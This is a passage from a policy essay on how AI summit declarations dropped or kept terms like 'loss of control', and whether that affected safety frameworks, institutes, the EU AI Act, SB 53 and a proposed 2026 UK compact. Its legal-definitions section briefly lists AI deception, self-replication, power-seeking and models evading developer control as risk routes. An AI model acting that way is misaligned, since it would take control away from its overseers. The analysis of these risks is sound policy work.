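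Words added to a text can strengthen it or merely add caveats, so Mach and colleagues classified all 886 revisions to one summary by purpose, giving each revision up to two. Scientists made 598 of the revisions before the approval session, and the other 288 came during it. Of the purposes assigned to revisions at the session, 15% were policy relevance and about 6% were changes to how heavily a finding was qualified. This suggests governments were not mainly adding hedges, although the classification relies on the judgement of researchers who chose the summary they knew best.

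The scientists' right of veto seems to matter. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*. The scientists had heard that there would be opposition and had prepared evidence for each sentence. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, and it ended up almost twice as long as in the draft.

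Some participants are less positive. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one lead author's experience, warns that scientists may avoid clear statements after repeated criticism. Mach and colleagues found that half of the summaries became easier to read, by a standard measure based on word and sentence length.

Governments edit AI declarations and scientists write the reports, so neither group has to persuade the other. A delegate in Paris who thought loss of control was far-fetched did not have to identify an error in Yoshua Bengio's report. Under the IPCC's rules, that delegate would have had to object in front of the scientists who wrote the report, and could not have removed the finding from the underlying report.

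The separation also has an advantage, since scientists don't need governments' permission to report worrying minority views. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, which draws lessons for AI from the IPCC, acknowledges that a focus on consensus may play down extreme possibilities. Loss of control is extreme and contested, so it might be played down in this way. But if governments did approve a sentence about it, they would find that sentence harder to ignore at the next summit.

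### Three things that people call dilution

Critics often say that a declaration has been watered down when it is weaker than they hoped. This can describe three quite different events.

| What happened | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators removed a term | It is in a draft but not in the adopted text | "Dangerous" at Bletchley |
| The host never included it | It is in expert texts but in no known draft | Market concentration at Hiroshima |
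| A government refused to endorse the text, and the term stayed | It is in the adopted text, and the objector is not on the list | References to the UN in Paris |

How supporters can get a missing term into a declaration depends on why it is missing. If a reluctant government forced negotiators to remove the term, a smaller group might be able to restore it. If the host never wanted the term, a smaller group will not help, as the G7's 2025 statement on AI shows. Another participant then has to propose it, or supporters have to wait for a different host.

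When a government declines to sign, the statement loses an endorsement but keeps its wording. That loss may be serious if the country is home to most of the leading AI companies. In Paris, France kept the references to the UN that the United States reportedly wanted removed. The phrase "market concentration", which Agence Europe singled out in its report, also stayed in, but the United States is not known to have objected to it.

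Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Davies that countries had refused to sign the Paris statement because it was weak. This is plausible for the UK, which complained of missing content, but it does not fit the reported American objections.

The first two categories are hard to tell apart when early drafts are missing. The known Paris drafts contain no warning of catastrophe, but an unpublished January version might have contained one. A host may also leave a term out because it expects another government to object, as the UK may have done with "loss of control" before Bletchley. Formally, such an omission is still the host's own choice.

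## Whether the lost wording made a practical difference

Most work on AI's dangers continued after the summit texts stopped mentioning them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks, the network of safety institutes survived under a new name, and rules with legal effect now define loss of control and catastrophic risk. But the wording mattered in at least one case, because EU legislators copied phrases from the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts into the AI Act.

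On one view, losing non-binding wording changes little because it never obliged governments to act. Those worried about dangerous models can test them or pass laws without a summit's permission, and the rest will ignore whatever they endorsed. On the other view, the wording matters because officials use declarations to put subjects on the next agenda and defend budgets, and legislators later reuse the phrases. Campos and Touzet leaned towards the second view in their RUSI commentary, which warned that the Paris summit could begin an "AI safety winter".

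If the wording of declarations has little practical effect, work on a danger should continue at about the same pace after declarations stop naming it. If the wording does matter, that work should slow down, and laws should contain recognisable phrases from the declarations. This test is rough because nobody can observe what would have happened if the Paris statement had kept the Bletchley wording.

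### The promises made at Seoul

The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any such proposals. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists a brief on thresholds on its *Publications* page, dated 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

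Governments later required thresholds but left companies to set them, as shown by the clauses quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Under the EU's code of practice, companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

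The companies did better than the ministers. By 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework. The table is based on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025.

| Status | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 12 |
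| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

Zhang and colleagues count the last two rows together, so they report that eight of the twenty broke their promise. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only seven of the signatories. It found that five had published frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not.

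Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. More than half of the frameworks were published in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This timing is the best evidence that a non-binding text changed what companies did, although some of the nine may have been preparing for EU rules.

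The frameworks are often weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve and found many of the commitments vague. Every signatory had promised at Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds, but according to METR, only eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development.

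Some of those conditions have since weakened. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, citing collective action problems (a company that stops alone may just fall behind the rest). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own by mid-2026.

This could support the second view. A company that is afraid to stop alone needs assurance that its rivals will stop too, and governments gave up one way to provide it when they dropped "clear monitoring" from the Paris draft. But monitoring alone would probably not have been enough, since the companies weakened their pledges even though METR and the Future of Life Institute were already checking them in public.

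### The safety institutes and their budgets

The network of safety institutes continued to meet even though the Paris statement left it out. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after talks in San Diego in late 2025, with the UK as coordinator. The announcement presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the missing word in its headline.

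The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the network, including France and the United States. The American institute therefore stayed even though its government had refused to endorse the Paris statement. Kenya is also a member, although it did not endorse the Seoul text that launched the network. So omitting the network from one declaration did not end it or stop it growing beyond its first supporters.

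The network dropped "safety" from its name as the declarations were using the word less and less. A body that measures "advanced AI" could in principle stop testing for dangerous abilities without contradicting its name. For now, the network's name seems to have changed more than its work, as with the "Trusted AI Commons" in New Delhi.

The claim that declarations justify budgets has less support. Araujo and colleagues report that the UK announced its taskforce on advanced models, the forerunner of its institute, in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Bletchley Declaration came more than six months later, so it can't have justified that funding. However, Araujo and colleagues also found that the preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced the first institutes in the United States and Japan, and the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. But the United States announced its institute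 at the time of the summit, so the event and the diplomacy around it probably mattered more than any sentence in the declaration.

British spending has grown since then, even though the New Delhi declaration, which the UK endorsed, does not mention risk. In November 2026 the government said its Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. How much of that is for testing models is unknown.

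### Where the terms have legal force

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Each defines a term that the Paris and New Delhi texts left out.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Loss of control | Catastrophic risk |
| Definition | Risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ..." | A "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
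| How it might happen | Deception, self-replication and power-seeking, among others | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |

California's SB 53 defines catastrophe, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. Under SB 53, a model escaping control is one way a catastrophe can happen, and companies can tell from the law's numerical thresholds roughly how much harm counts. The EU definition sets no such threshold.

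The EU code and SB 53 both have practical consequences. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million. New York has passed a law with nearly identical text, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Zhang and colleagues.

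The clearest borrowing from a declaration is in the AI Act. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". One of them, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", uses the exact Bletchley wording. Others come from the G7 code, including models "making copies of themselves" and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

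EU legislators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, about five weeks after Bletchley, so they had both texts available when they needed a list of dangers. They copied the softened wording on control. If the Bletchley negotiators had kept the draft's clause about AI systems that seek influence, that clause might now be in a recital of a binding law. Recitals do not create duties by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. The later omissions in Paris and New Delhi did not affect the Act's recitals.

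The evidence for the code and SB 53 is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. The Seoul commitments had helped spread those frameworks, so a summit text probably influenced the rules indirectly. SB 53 and the Bletchley Declaration both use the word "catastrophic", but it was common in writing about AI risk long before California used it.

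Company frameworks are unlikely to be the only source of the EU's wording on loss of control. Of the twelve that METR compared, only Naver's and xAI's listed "loss of control" as a threat under that name. Experts could influence the EU's text more directly than the summit declarations. Yoshua Bengio, whose reports only informed the summit negotiators, helped to lead the drafting of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and is listed as a chair on the chapter's title page.

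### What competition authorities did

Competition authorities addressed market concentration without waiting for governments to mention it in a declaration. In July 2024, two months before the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact, the British, EU and American authorities issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. It named concentrated control of key inputs, such as specialised chips and data, as a risk.

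The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also examined partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, and in March 2025 it reached the same decision about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on similar partnerships in January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to apply the stricter rules of its Digital Markets Act to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

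These authorities were applying existing competition laws and had reason to act whether or not a declaration mentioned the subject. There is no sign that they drew on the Compact or the Paris statement. The French authority took part in an event during the Paris summit, but it had already published its opinion on generative AI in June 2024.

None of this has obviously reduced market concentration. The British minister Liz Kendall says in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. Market concentration fits the first view best, because the term appeared in two adopted texts and disappeared from the next, and neither change seems to have affected the authorities or the market.

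### The return of "control" in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. The Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

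- AI does what people want, and they can "tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first phrase goes further than the "human oversight" in the Global Digital Compact, because it requires people to be able to intervene as well as watch. Burnham also described one way people could lose control, which is through AI that improves itself without human direction. But his main phrase resembles China's own "under human control", which may make it easier for China to accept. The announcement does not mention catastrophe or market concentration.

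Burnham's stated reasons were recent. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter on the growing risks. The institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two summit texts had left the subject out, but the British institute had kept working on it and helped to bring it back.

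Stanciuc (2026) had already described the plan in September, before the speech, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. No text of the compact is public yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham said that waiting for the November 2027 G20 summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

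The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina in September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government as obstacles to Burnham's plan. According to the summary, the UK will probably seek consensus on technical standards first.

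Even when the leader hosting a negotiation supports a word, it may not reach the final text. At the G20 in November 2025, Narendra Modi called for a global compact based on "human oversight" and "safety-by-design", among other principles, according to The Assam Tribune's *AI must enhance, not replace, human capability, PM Modi tells G20 Summit*. The declaration from India's summit three months later contained neither "oversight" nor "safety".

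Negotiating the non-binding Manchester Compact could also delay binding rules. The UK plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take a long time, British companies and the public will wait longer for that law.

The next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, comes five months before the G20 leaders meet. The Swiss government set out its broad plans in August 2026 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026), but no draft declaration appears to be public. Switzerland wants wider participation and closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses of AI, according to La Télé. If governments in Geneva accept a sentence on human control, the UK could bring it to the G20 as agreed language. If they leave it out,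 Burnham's negotiators will have to argue for it from scratch or go back to the Bletchley text.
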